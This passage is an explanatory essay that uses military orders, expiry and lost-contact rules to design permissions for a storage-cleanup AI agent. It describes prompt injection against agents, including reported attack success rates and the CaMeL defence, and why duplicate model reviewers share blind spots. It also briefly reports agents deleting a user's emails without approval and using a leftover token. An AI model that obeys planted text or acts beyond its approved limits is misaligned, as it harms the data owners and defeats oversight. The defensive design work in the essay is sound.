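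Prompt injection has no close military counterpart. Enemies forge orders and plant false reports, but a forged order has to appear to come from a superior, whereas planted text may influence an agent simply because the agent reads it.

How often this works depends on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks. No attack succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. But when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, but a low success rate per attempt still offers little protection if an attacker can plant text in hundreds of files.

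### Signatures and a second channel

A company can protect the permission itself with a digital signature, which relies on two linked keys. The head of infrastructure keeps a private key for signing, and the deletion tool holds a public key for checking signatures. The process works like this:

1. The head of infrastructure writes the permission and signs it with the private key.
2. The tool uses the public key to check the signature against the text. If anybody has changed a character, the check fails.
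3. The tool looks up whether the owner of that key may approve this kind of permission.

Anyone who steals either copy of a shared table of codes can impersonate the other side, but a thief who copies the tool's public key can only check signatures, not create them.

The tool has to check that an order is genuine, because the words "signed by the head of infrastructure" in a file don't prove to the model that the head of infrastructure signed it. Even a valid signature on the owner's instructions would not stop the model from following unsigned text elsewhere.

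A signature also does not prove that the signer understood the document. An attacker who controls the manager's laptop might display a harmless change while the manager signs a dangerous one. The tool can guard against this by asking for confirmation through a second channel, such as an app on the manager's phone that the agent cannot reach. The tool should not accept the change until the manager confirms it. It should also write the confirmation message itself, because "This change adds 3,400 volumes in the customer account" is much more useful than an agent's description of the change as routine.

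### Keeping planted text from choosing actions

The agent still has to read unsigned text to do its work. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues propose CaMeL, a system that limits what such text can do. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material and extracts facts from it, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

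Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to a client whose address is in some meeting notes. Planted text in the notes cannot add a step that deletes the report, because the first model has already written the program without seeing the notes. The text could still supply a false address. But the interpreter tracks where the address came from, so the policy can block the email or require the user's approval because other people can edit the notes. Shi and colleagues' rules check a tool call's arguments, whereas CaMeL also checks where those arguments came from.

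CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%. That is a modest loss in performance for an agent that can delete things, although CaMeL too depends on well-written policies.

This approach reduces performance more when an agent cannot predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model plans all the steps, including alternatives for different situations, before the agent looks at the screen. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker cannot add new steps, but a fake button or message may lead the agent to choose the wrong one of its planned alternatives.

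The storage agent's work is more predictable, so this design suits it. The first model could write a program that lists the volumes, applies the conditions and requests deletions. The second model could read each volume's description and answer only whether it mentions invoices. An attacker who planted text in a description might cause a false "no", but could not use that text to instruct the agent to delete the customer archive.

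### Signed permission to buy something

Online payments offer an example of authority that other parties can verify. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, designed to let AI agents make purchases and let merchants check that customers had approved them. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the customer has authorised.

A customer who is present signs a mandate for the exact goods and price. To have an agent buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, a customer signs a different mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price and a time. Google's announcement calls these conditions the "rules of engagement". Once they are met, the agent can complete the purchase without the customer present, and the signed record can help settle a later dispute.

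This is close to what the storage agent needs, which is a permission that somebody signs in advance and a separate system can check. It also has the same weakness as any authentic order. If the mandate allows "a good winter coat for under $200", a fake review might persuade the agent to buy a bad coat for $190. The merchant can verify the signature and the price, but not whether the customer would like the coat. More precise conditions would reduce this problem.

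### Why two reviewers may be little better than one

A company might also have a second model review what the first has approved. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of bad orders. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of bad orders (0.05 × 0.05) will pass both reviews.

Suppose the second reviewer shares four fifths of the first one's mistakes and otherwise errs 5% of the time. Both then approve 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 4.05% of bad orders. Out of 10,000 bad orders, one reviewer would approve 500, two independent reviewers would both approve 25, and these two would both approve 405.

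Two copies of the same model are likely to resemble the second pair, because they have the same training and therefore the same blind spots. Planted text that fools one may well fool the other if both read it. The four-fifths overlap is only an illustration. A company can estimate the real overlap by giving both copies the same bad requests and counting how many of the first copy's mistakes the second repeats.

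Using a different model for the second check may help, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes because they are trained on similar material. It is usually better for the second check to use different evidence. The deletion tool can look up the volume's last use in the provider's records, where text planted in a description has no effect. A human reviewer can phone the volume's owner instead of reading the same summary as the model.

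The company's rule for combining votes also affects how often orders are wrongly approved or blocked. If any two of five independent reviewers can approve an order, at least two will wrongly approve a bad one about 2.3% of the time, roughly nine times as often as when there are only two reviewers and both must agree. But requiring everyone to agree blocks more good orders. If two independent reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of good orders, together they will block almost 10%. This is reasonable for the storage agent because it can wait.

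### The storage agent's verification clause

The company adds this clause to the permission:

> The deletion tool accepts this permission, a wider version of it or a waiver only if the head of infrastructure has signed it and confirmed it on a separate device that the agent cannot reach. A company lawyer must first confirm that the company may delete the data. Nothing the agent reads while working, including volume descriptions and messages from other agents, can give it authority. Each request must give the volume's identifier and name, and the tool must refuse the request if they do not match. A reviewing model may block a deletion but may not waive a check. The agent may decline a deletion and must record why, but it may not refuse a hold.

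An engineer can put deletions on hold with an ordinary company login, without a signature or a second confirmation. If an intruder steals that login and orders a false hold, the company pays for some extra storage until the head of infrastructure lifts the hold. A false order to widen the permission could cause the company to lose its customers' data, so orders to widen it should go through the slower check.

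## Expiry, replacement and cancellation of authority

A signature on the storage agent's permission shows who approved it, but not whether the approval is still in force. A permission that the head of infrastructure signed in January will still pass a signature check in November, even if the company has since found a new use for the test account. Authority can end when a time limit runs out, when a newer order replaces it or when somebody cancels it. Armed forces rely on time limits less than one might expect.

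### Authority with no end date

The US standing rules of June 2005 apply until somebody rescinds them. Just Security, a website on national security law, reports that the rules first appeared in 1994 and were last updated in 2005. The copy released by the Department of Defense is marked "current as of 18 June 2008", but its record of changes is blank and every page comes from the original edition, so a review in 2008 apparently left the rules unchanged. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) gave the same review date in a list of directives, and the rules were still on the list in January 2026, more than 20 years after they were issued.

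Rules for particular missions can also be open-ended. When the 2005 version replaced the earlier standing rules, it kept the mission rules the Secretary of Defense had already approved, "unless otherwise noted". A rule for a single deployment could therefore outlast the standing rules it supplemented.

There is a good reason to leave the base layer without an expiry date. If the standing rules lapsed because an official forgot to renew them, every ship at sea would lose its guidance at once. A captain with an aircraft approaching is usually better off with old guidance than with none. The storage agent, by contrast, can safely stop deleting things if its permission lapses.

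Open-ended rules can contain small errors that nobody notices. The 2005 instruction cancels three earlier ones by name, including 3123.01B, but still lists the 3123.01 series, which covers navigation after a Cuban attack on US ships or aircraft, as further guidance. An officer who followed the reference would probably be looking for a document that no longer applied. The instruction also supersedes any guidance that conflicts with it, so each commander has to work out what conflicts.

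### Authority that runs out

Air forces grant much of their authority one day at a time. An air tasking order assigns missions to crews, and according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures* (2024), each order has a 24-hour execution period. If Tuesday's order includes an attack on a bridge, the attack does not automatically carry over to Wednesday. A planner has to include it in Wednesday's order, and by then may have learned that refugees are using the bridge.

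Daily expiry takes a lot of work because a new order must be ready when the current one ends. At any moment, the staff have five orders in planning, execution or assessment. A company whose agents' permissions expire every night also needs a person or program to prepare the next set.

Other limits combine time with place. A formal airspace coordination area, which protects friendly aircraft from friendly artillery, has a lowest and highest altitude, a position on the map and the times when it applies. Some areas are marked "on order" instead of given times, and take effect when a commander says so. A crew that flies out of an area loses its protection even though nobody has cancelled the area.

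Short time limits only work if everyone hears about the changes. Kill boxes are areas where commanders have coordinated in advance so that crews can attack targets quickly. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) recommends that every kill box appear on the airspace control order, the shared document that sets out who may use which airspace and when. In the first days of past large operations, staff may have updated that order up to 12 times a day. If a kill box is missing from it, some pilots or artillery crews may not know it exists.

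Expiry is also dangerous for rules that protect something. US forces can mark a no-fire area around a place they do not want to hit, and the map symbol includes the times when the area is in effect. If the time runs out while people are still sheltering there, they lose protection they still need. The company should therefore let the storage agent's permission expire but keep the protected list in force until a person removes an entry. A temporary exception to the list should expire too, because it is a permission.

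### How one message replaces another

A rule can also end when a newer message replaces it. Messages between headquarters have serial numbers for this purpose. The text released by the Department of Defense includes two sample authorisations about a border conflict between Purple and Yellow, both US allies. Serial One orders US forces to stay neutral and keep at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. By Serial Two, the conflict has died down, but a third country, Orange, may try to restart it. Serial Two lifts the 50-mile limit so that US ships can watch Orange's forces.

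| Measure | Serial One | Serial Two |
|---|---|---|
| 257: stay 50 nautical miles from the coasts | In force | Cancelled |
| 340: covers US merchant ships | In force | Still in force |
| 249A: keep Orange's forces in sight | Not included | New |
| 288: warn off intruding Orange forces | Not included | New |

Serial Two refers to an earlier message and asks for an acknowledgement. If a ship does not acknowledge Serial Two, the sender knows that the ship's captain may still be keeping 50 miles out.

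The fourth paragraph of the message cancels measure 257, "remain outside 50 NM". A reader who doesn't know that this paragraph is reserved for cancelled measures could easily read the entry as an instruction to stay away. The closing remarks explain in plain words that the limit no longer applies.

Cole and colleagues use a similar format with five paragraphs: the background, new rules, cancelled rules, earlier rules that remain in force, and remarks. Each message gives the full text of the rules, so a commander needs to keep only the latest one. If messages gave only the changes, a commander who missed one could misunderstand all the later ones.

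A full list also makes errors easier to find. Let F be the set of rules in force before a message arrives, C the rules it cancels and N the new ones. Afterwards the rules in force should be (F \ C) ∪ N, the old rules without the cancelled ones, plus the new ones. The paragraph on earlier rules should therefore match F \ C. In the American example, F contains 257 and 340, C contains 257, and N contains 249A and 288, so the ships end up with 249A, 288 and 340. If a clerk left 340 out of the message, only a captain who still had Serial One could notice, so it is worth comparing the two messages before discarding the old one.

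The sample Sanremo authorisation grants 20C in one paragraph and 20D in the next, a mistake readers can catch by checking the full text of the rule. The implementation message, which passes the new rule down to the task force, also has the same subject line as the authorisation it implements, "ROEAUTH Serial One". Someone who files messages by subject could confuse the two, although only the implementation message can contain restrictions added by the commander of the operation.

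Some numbering systems make lost messages easier to detect than others. Cole and colleagues number the messages for each operation in sequence. Under the US system, a headquarters numbers all its approvals in one series, even when they go to different units. It might send Approval Serial Five to one unit and Approval Serial Six to another. If the first unit next receives Serial Seven, it cannot tell from the number alone whether it has missed a message. Each agent's permission should therefore have its own series of version numbers.

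A replacement can also fail because the equipment cannot handle it. Fillman and DeFore describe how the US military rewrote its procedures for kill boxes while its planning software still depended on a message format from 2004. The 2014 and 2018 manuals contained instructions that crews could not carry out in that software. Units had invented local workarounds, and the manual writers did not discover the problem until a review in 2020. A year later the military tested a format that the old systems could process.

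Permissions for agents can go wrong the same way. Suppose the head of infrastructure adds the condition "not during an audit" to a deletion permission, but the deletion tool cannot check for audits. If the tool ignores conditions it does not recognise, the new version will be broader than intended. The tool should reject the whole version and report the problem. It should also stop deleting, because the head of infrastructure has evidently decided that the old version is no longer good enough.

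### An order that lasted 29 years

In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer, to the Philippine island of Lubang. It ordered him to hamper the enemy and forbade him to surrender or take his own life. Japan surrendered the following August, but Onoda stayed in the hills with three other soldiers.

The four men read in leaflets that the war was over. One leaflet carried an order to surrender from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines. The men studied the leaflets and decided they were forgeries. One man left the group in 1949. In 1952 aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families, which Onoda also took for a trick. His two remaining companions died in clashes, in 1954 and 1972. The group reportedly killed as many as 30 islanders.

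In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and asked him to come home. Onoda said he would stop only if a superior officer ordered him to. The Japanese government tracked down his former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller. Taniguchi flew to Lubang and read out an order to cease all military activity. Onoda then handed over his rifle, more than 28 years after the war ended.

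Onoda checked whether his orders were genuine, and he had reason to suspect enemy propaganda. But he demanded at least as much proof to stop as he would have needed to start, and his orders had no end date. If they had required confirmation from headquarters every six months, his mission would have ended in 1945 or 1946, when none came. The army had reason to omit such a condition because it expected him to keep fighting behind enemy lines without contact.

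That reason does not apply to cleaning up storage, and the company already requires less proof for a hold than for a wider permission. The company should also not depend on one particular person to cancel a permission. By 1974 Onoda's commander was a civilian, and the army they had both served in no longer existed. Managers change jobs often, so the permission should name the post of head of infrastructure instead of the person who holds it.

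### Credentials that expire

Software can end authority without sending anyone a message. A credential can include an end time, which the system receiving it checks against its own clock. Amazon Web Services offers temporary credentials that typically last an hour and can last as little as 15 minutes. The holder of a macaroon, a type of credential, can also add a restriction such as "before 2:00 a.m." and pass on the shorter-lived version.

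Revocation is harder, because word of the cancellation has to reach every system that accepts the credential. The issuer can publish a revocation list, which gives the serial numbers of credentials it cancelled before they expired. If the deletion tool downloads the list once an hour, a cancelled credential may keep working for up to an hour, and for half an hour on average. The issuer can leave out credentials that have since expired, so short lifetimes also keep the list short.

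The tool also needs a rule for when it cannot get the list. Web browsers have often accepted a website's certificate, which proves the site's identity, when they could not check whether its issuer had revoked it. That keeps websites working during a network fault, but an attacker who blocks the check can keep using a revoked certificate. A tool that deletes things should instead refuse every request until it has a recent list.

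Revocation also fails if people overlook a credential. In October 2023, attackers stole credentials belonging to the internet company Cloudflare by breaking into Okta, a company that manages logins. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials but missed one token and three accounts, which it wrongly believed were unused. In November the attackers used them to get into its internal systems. If the credentials had expired after a few days, the attackers could not have used them, even though Cloudflare had missed them.

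An administrator can avoid some of this risk by revoking credentials by date. Amazon's system can refuse every temporary credential issued for a role before a chosen time, so the administrator does not have to identify the stolen ones. Programs doing legitimate work must then get new credentials, which would disrupt the storage agent's work only slightly.

Permissions also tend to outlast the tasks they were granted for. The token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains still worked when the company's agent found it. If the token had been set to expire after an hour, it would probably have been useless by then. Approvals given to coding agents can persist in the same way. In 2025, a Claude Code user who approved a shell command and chose not to be asked again granted that approval permanently for the project, while the same choice for file edits lasted only until the end of the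 session. A programmer who approved a cleanup command for one afternoon could easily have forgotten about it by the next month.

### Limits that an agent forgets

An agent may also keep its task but lose the limits on that task when the software running the agent summarizes a long conversation. For example, the summary may keep "clean up the inbox" but leave out "ask me first".

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, without her approval. Yue wrote on X that she had told the agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete or archive, but to take no action until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program condensed the conversation, and by her account the agent lost the instruction to wait.

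The test inbox had been too small to reveal the problem. To check whether an agent keeps to its limits, a company should test it on copies of the data, with a task long enough to force several summaries.

Time limits are especially easy to lose when permissions are summarized. If an engineer tells an agent, "You may delete the old test volumes tonight," a summary might record only that the engineer allowed the deletion. A week later, the agent could honestly report that it had permission. A summary can also omit cancellations, for example by including an approval from Monday but not the message that withdrew it on Tuesday.

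A deny rule is enough for permanent restrictions. For permissions that change, the deletion tool should store the official text, its version number and its end time. The agent should read the current version at the start of each run and include the version number in every request. If the agent cites version 3 after the head of infrastructure has issued version 4, the tool should refuse the request and return the new text. A company can use this process to follow the US instruction that commanders make sure only the latest serial is in use throughout the force.

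### How long a permission should last

A shorter permission limits the damage an agent can do after the reason for the permission has gone, but somebody has to renew it more often. Suppose an agent works around the clock, making r deletions an hour under a permission that lasts T hours. The reason for the permission stops applying at a random moment, perhaps because a customer starts using the test account. Nobody tells the agent, so it keeps deleting until the permission expires.

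If every moment is equally likely, on average half the period remains when the reason lapses. The agent therefore makes rT/2 more deletions on average, and rT at worst. At 20 deletions an hour, the averages are:

| Permission lasts | Deletions after the reason has gone | Renewals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 240 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 2.5 | 96 |

Halving the length of the permission halves the unwanted deletions and doubles the renewals. Shortening it from a day to an hour prevents 230 deletions and requires 23 more renewals. Shortening it again, from an hour to 15 minutes, prevents only another 7.5 deletions and requires 72 more renewals. If the renewals need a person's attention, the second reduction is probably not worth it.

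A cap on deletions reduces unwanted deletions without adding any renewals. Suppose the agent may make at most k deletions under one permission and starts work as soon as the permission begins. It reaches the cap after k/r hours, so no deletions follow if the reason for the permission lapses later than that. If the reason lapses earlier, k/2 deletions follow on average. The overall average is (k/rT) × (k/2), or k²/(2rT). With a cap of 20, a 24-hour permission allows an average of about 0.4 unwanted deletions instead of 240, and never more than 20.

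This comparison makes the cap look slightly better than it is, because an agent that makes 20 deletions a day instead of 480 also does much less useful work, but the storage agent does not need 480. The cap also has to count deletions across renewals. If the count reset every 15 minutes, a cap of 20 would allow up to 1,920 deletions a day.

The calculation assumes that all deletions are equally harmful, but deleting a customer's only copy of a file could do more harm than deleting 240 useless test files. Expiry and caps limit the number of mistakes, while the protected list and the backup limit the harm each one can do.

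### When renewal defeats expiry

The figures in the table also assume that the permission is not renewed once the reason for it has gone. If a program renews a 15-minute credential whenever the agent asks, and checks only that the previous one was valid, the agent can keep its access indefinitely.

A short expiry still gives some protection against theft when renewal is automatic. A thief who copies a 15-minute credential but cannot renew it has at most 15 minutes to use it. But many systems also give an application a refresh token, a second credential for obtaining new ones. A thief who also steals the refresh token can keep obtaining new credentials until someone revokes the token.

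Revocation can take days. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat program for sales teams, to copy data from its customers' accounts at the software company Salesforce. Google's security researchers found that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers had reached hundreds of companies by 20 August, when Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, revoked all of Drift's active tokens, including its refresh tokens.

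An automatic renewal is useful only if it rechecks whether the agent should have the authority. For the storage agent, a program could confirm that the permission is the latest version, that nobody has put deletions on hold and that the test account still contains only test data. But the program cannot discover every reason to stop. If managers decide in a meeting to let customers use the account next week, the program cannot detect that decision until somebody updates the records.

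A person therefore needs to renew the permission from time to time, but people can renew it without thinking. Users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, and a manager who receives a renewal request every morning may develop the same habit. A monthly request with a short report would work better. The report could list what the agent deleted, what it refused to delete, which owners objected and whether anyone had to restore a volume. If the manager doesn't respond, the permission should end.

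The manager should also have to state the reason for the renewal. "The test account gains about 60 unused volumes a month" is a better reason than "still needed", because somebody can check the number and let the permission lapse if it falls to two.

### Time and area limits on autonomous weapons

Similar limits have come up in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In 2023 the group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target such a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended similar limits in 2021.

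The case for limits on duration, area and scale resembles the exposure calculation. A commander who launches an armed drone to watch a road at dawn may know that no civilians are nearby, but by noon there may be a market beside the road. The commander's original judgement becomes less reliable the longer the drone operates and the wider the area it covers. A limit on scale, such as a maximum number of attacks, works like the cap on deletions.

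The experts' text sets no limit in hours or square kilometres. A single number would be hard to justify, since an hour over open sea may be safer than a minute over a city. The words "when necessary" also give each government considerable discretion. But the same convention's 1996 protocol sets precise time limits for some mines. At least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must deactivate most of the others, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

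The mines need a backup because the first mechanism sometimes fails, and software needs one for the same reason. A fault in the deletion tool might make it ignore the permission's end date, so the credential the tool uses with the cloud provider should expire on the same date. The provider would then refuse the tool's requests even if the tool had wrongly accepted the agent's request.

### The storage agent's expiry clause

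The company adds this clause to the permission:

> This permission expires 30 days after the head of infrastructure signs it or after 300 deletions, whichever comes first. The deletion tool's credential must expire no later than the permission. Sub-agents' credentials last one hour, and the tool may renew them only if this version of the permission is still the latest and deletions are not on hold. Only the head of infrastructure may renew the permission, after reading a report of what the agent deleted and refused to delete. Any engineer may revoke the permission immediately. Each new version must have the next number, contain the full text and list what has changed. The protected list and other prohibitions do not expire.

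The agent may delete up to 20 volumes a night, or 600 in 30 days. If it always used its full allowance and the reason for the permission lapsed at a random moment in that period, it would delete an average of 300 volumes after the lapse. The cap of 300 reduces that average to 75. The cap also helps catch errors. If the account normally produces about 60 unused volumes a month, an agent that reaches 300 is probably relying on a faulty label or search, and a person should check before it continues.

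The seven-day warning can run past the permission's expiry. If the tool warns a volume's owner on day 28, the deletion falls due on day 35, after the permission has expired. The tool must not treat the warning as authority to delete. If the head of infrastructure has renewed the permission by then, the tool can delete the volume after checking it against the new version. If the new version allows deletion sooner or in a way the warning did not mention, the tool should send a new warning and wait another seven days.

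Expiry and revocation prevent new deletions, but they do not necessarily stop one that the provider has already begun.

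## Lost contact and recall of action under way

To stop a deletion already under way, an engineer has to get a message to the agent carrying it out. If the network has failed, the message will not arrive and the agent cannot ask for instructions, so the company has to decide in advance what an agent may do when out of contact. Armed forces have settled this question differently for nuclear commanders, air defence crews and autonomous weapons.

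### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

Under predelegation, a superior gives a subordinate authority in advance to use if they lose contact. The strongest case for it comes from nuclear weapons. A Soviet attack in the 1950s might have killed the President or cut Washington's communications within minutes. If only the President could have ordered a response, the Soviet Union could have hoped to prevent retaliation by striking Washington first.

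In May 1957 President Eisenhower signed guidelines for authorising nuclear weapons use in advance, and in late 1959 he approved detailed instructions. The commanders who held this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers, and of the European and Atlantic commands (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. According to the National Security Archive, he also did not want them to pass the authority down, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

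The authority applied only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the President or a successor, in the words of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The instructions described major attacks, such as missiles launched at the United States from a submarine or a large assault on American forces abroad, so a border skirmish would not qualify. The permitted response depended on where the attack fell. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas, a commander who could not reach the President could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not automatically against Soviet territory. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States, SAC's commander had instructions to strike back at the Soviet Union.

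Commanders had to "make every effort" to consult the President first, as far as they could without losing their forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the Atlantic commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible. The authority lasted only until somebody could reach the President or a successor.

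These limits made predelegation safer, but it was still very dangerous. Officers in a headquarters at sea may be unable to tell whether a cable has failed or the capital has been destroyed. Trying every channel helps, because independent channels seldom fail together by accident. Burr also points out that the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

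Under the Atlantic memorandum, the commander also had to warn the crews of manned forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Bombers took hours to arrive, which left time for the President to regain contact and change the order, while ballistic missiles could not be recalled. SAC used the bombers' long flight as a safeguard. Crews could take off on warning and fly to a point short of Soviet territory, but they turned back unless they received an order to continue, so a crew that lost contact on the way would return home.

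Parts of the instructions remain classified. The State Department's published copies omit three whole pages of the SAC memorandum and six of the Atlantic one, along with most of the passages on procedures and operational limits. The government released more text in 2001 but withheld some, apparently because a defence official argued that it related to war plans still in effect. Historians therefore cannot be sure whether gaps in the wording gave commanders more freedom than Eisenhower intended.

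### Air defence units on their own

In US doctrine, an air defence unit that has lost all communication with higher headquarters is in "autonomous operation". Its commander takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets. But the loss of contact does not make an unidentified aircraft hostile, and the rules about how sure a crew must be still matter.

The crew keeps its authority when it loses contact because a missile may arrive within a minute, and the enemy may have caused the radio failure. But the crew may then have worse evidence for deciding whether to fire. Headquarters can combine reports from many radars, while an isolated battery sees only what its own equipment detects. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had this problem.

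### A weapon that must stop or ask

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, takes a more cautious approach to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits their commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. If its radio link is down, it cannot get that input and has to stop.

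Lost contact alone does not trigger this rule, so a weapon that loses its link may carry on if it can still finish within its limits. The Department of Defense included only a time limit in the 2012 version, and the current text adds a geographic limit. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that this means the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

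The 2012 version also had a sentence requiring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be unable to choose new targets if communications failed. The 2023 version leaves this sentence out, although it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive may change soon, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for a newer version. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. It also argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The 2023 text excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not govern a company's deletion agent. It is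 still a useful model because it requires the weapon's designers to decide what happens when the limits no longer fit the situation.

Armed forces have a strong reason to build weapons that keep working, rather than stop, when they lose contact. Most of today's drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose their link, according to CSIS, and an enemy can break that link by jamming it.

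### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

Permission can also depend on how good the weapon's evidence is. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed such a rule in an article published by the Modern War Institute in August 2026. Oktenli's example is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles while it looks for a target. Its link fails, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke obscures the target, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the picture clears for a few seconds. If one good reading is enough to restore permission, the drone may attack on evidence that is still mostly bad.

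Oktenli proposes that systems "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A single failure of a mandatory condition removes the permission at once. To restore it, the system needs good evidence that persists, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these. Which of these it needs depends on the mission, since a defensive system under heavy attack cannot wait as long as a drone near civilians.

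Without such a rule, a weapon may switch repeatedly between being allowed and forbidden to fire, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". A thermostat avoids a similar problem by using two temperatures. It might turn the boiler on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that a small draught does not keep switching it on and off.

Persistence can greatly delay a mistaken return of permission. Suppose a weapon checks its sensors once a second, and interference leaves each check with a one in four chance of looking clean. If one clean check restores permission, the weapon regains it after four seconds on average. If the weapon needs n clean checks in a row, each with probability p, the average wait is (p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p) checks. For five in a row, that is 1,364 seconds, or about 23 minutes. Once the interference has ended, the extra checks add only a few seconds.

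The calculation assumes that each check is independent. An enemy who knows the rule could stop jamming for exactly five seconds, so the number of checks should not be the only safeguard. A reading from a different kind of sensor, or confirmation from an operator, would be harder to fake.

Oktenli would have the military apply the rule in four steps:

1. Define what must be true for each class of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it.
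2. Set separate conditions for losing a permission and regaining it.
3. Tie a restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track or the software version changes before the weapon fires, the permission lapses.
4. Have testers attack the recovery process with jamming and decoys, and record when permissions disappear and return.

An obvious objection is that an enemy who knows that poor evidence disarms a weapon will jam it continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving full authority in place "converts uncertainty into permission". The weapon should lose only the permissions that depended on the missing evidence. It could still navigate, keep watching, relay data or return to a chosen area, and it might attack some classes of target that several onboard sensors can confirm.

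This reply justifies narrowing the permission, but it does not fully answer the objection. A drone that can watch a missile launcher but not attack it is much less useful, and the enemy gains some protection. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else is near the launcher. Oktenli offers no test results showing how often the rule would prevent a wrong attack or a justified one.

In software, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that an agent's authority should shrink when evidence about its behaviour no longer supports that authority. The agent might face lower numerical limits, a narrower scope or more approvals instead of a complete shutdown. The paper did not test this part of the design. For the storage agent, this would mean letting the finder keep listing volumes while the remover waits.

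*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines agents that earn more authority by performing well. Evidence of competence accumulates during a session, so the agent's authority can only increase unless a rule makes the evidence decay. To guard against false evidence, the paper proposes a fixed ceiling on the authority an agent can earn. Even if an attacker controls all the evidence, every effect of the agent's actions stays within the scope of that ceiling. With such a ceiling on recovery after lost contact, a faked all-clear could restore the agent's old permission but could not widen it.

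### What waiting costs

The right rule depends on what happens while the agent or commander waits, and on how much harm a wrong action could do.

| Out of contact | Cost of waiting | Cost of a wrong action | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear commander during an attack | The enemy may destroy the remaining forces | Nuclear war by mistake | At most, narrow authority that ends when contact returns |
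| Air defence crew | A missile may hit the crew or what it defends | Shooting down an airliner or a friendly aircraft | Keep the existing rules |
| Armed drone over a road | The target may escape | Civilian deaths | Stop attacking and keep watching, or return |
| Security agent during an intrusion | Malicious software may spread | Disconnecting an important machine | Keep a narrow emergency authority for a short time |
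| Storage agent | A small storage bill | Loss of a customer's data | Stop deleting |

Let W be the cost of waiting, H the harm from a wrong deletion and q the chance that the company would now forbid the deletion. Continuing makes sense only if (1 − q)W is greater than qH. Suppose that waiting until morning costs $3 and a wrong deletion would cost $50,000. The agent should then stop unless q is below about 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000. If an engineer could restore the data for $200, the threshold would rise to about 1.5%. These figures are illustrative, but a company that has lost contact with its agent can seldom be sure that nothing has changed.

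A security agent is different because an intruder may cut its connection on purpose. If the agent stopped work whenever it lost contact, the intruder could easily disable it. The company could let it keep disconnecting infected machines for 30 minutes, within its usual limits. Like Eisenhower's commanders, it should first try other ways to reach a person, such as a text message over a mobile network. Lost contact should not count as a sign of infection, because networks often fail for ordinary reasons.

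### When stopping does damage

Stopping is safe only if the work can be left as it is. Suppose an agent moves 10,000 customer accounts to a new database by copying each account and then deleting the original. If it stops after 6,000, the old database lacks 6,000 customers and the new one lacks 4,000. A website connected to either database will reject some valid accounts.

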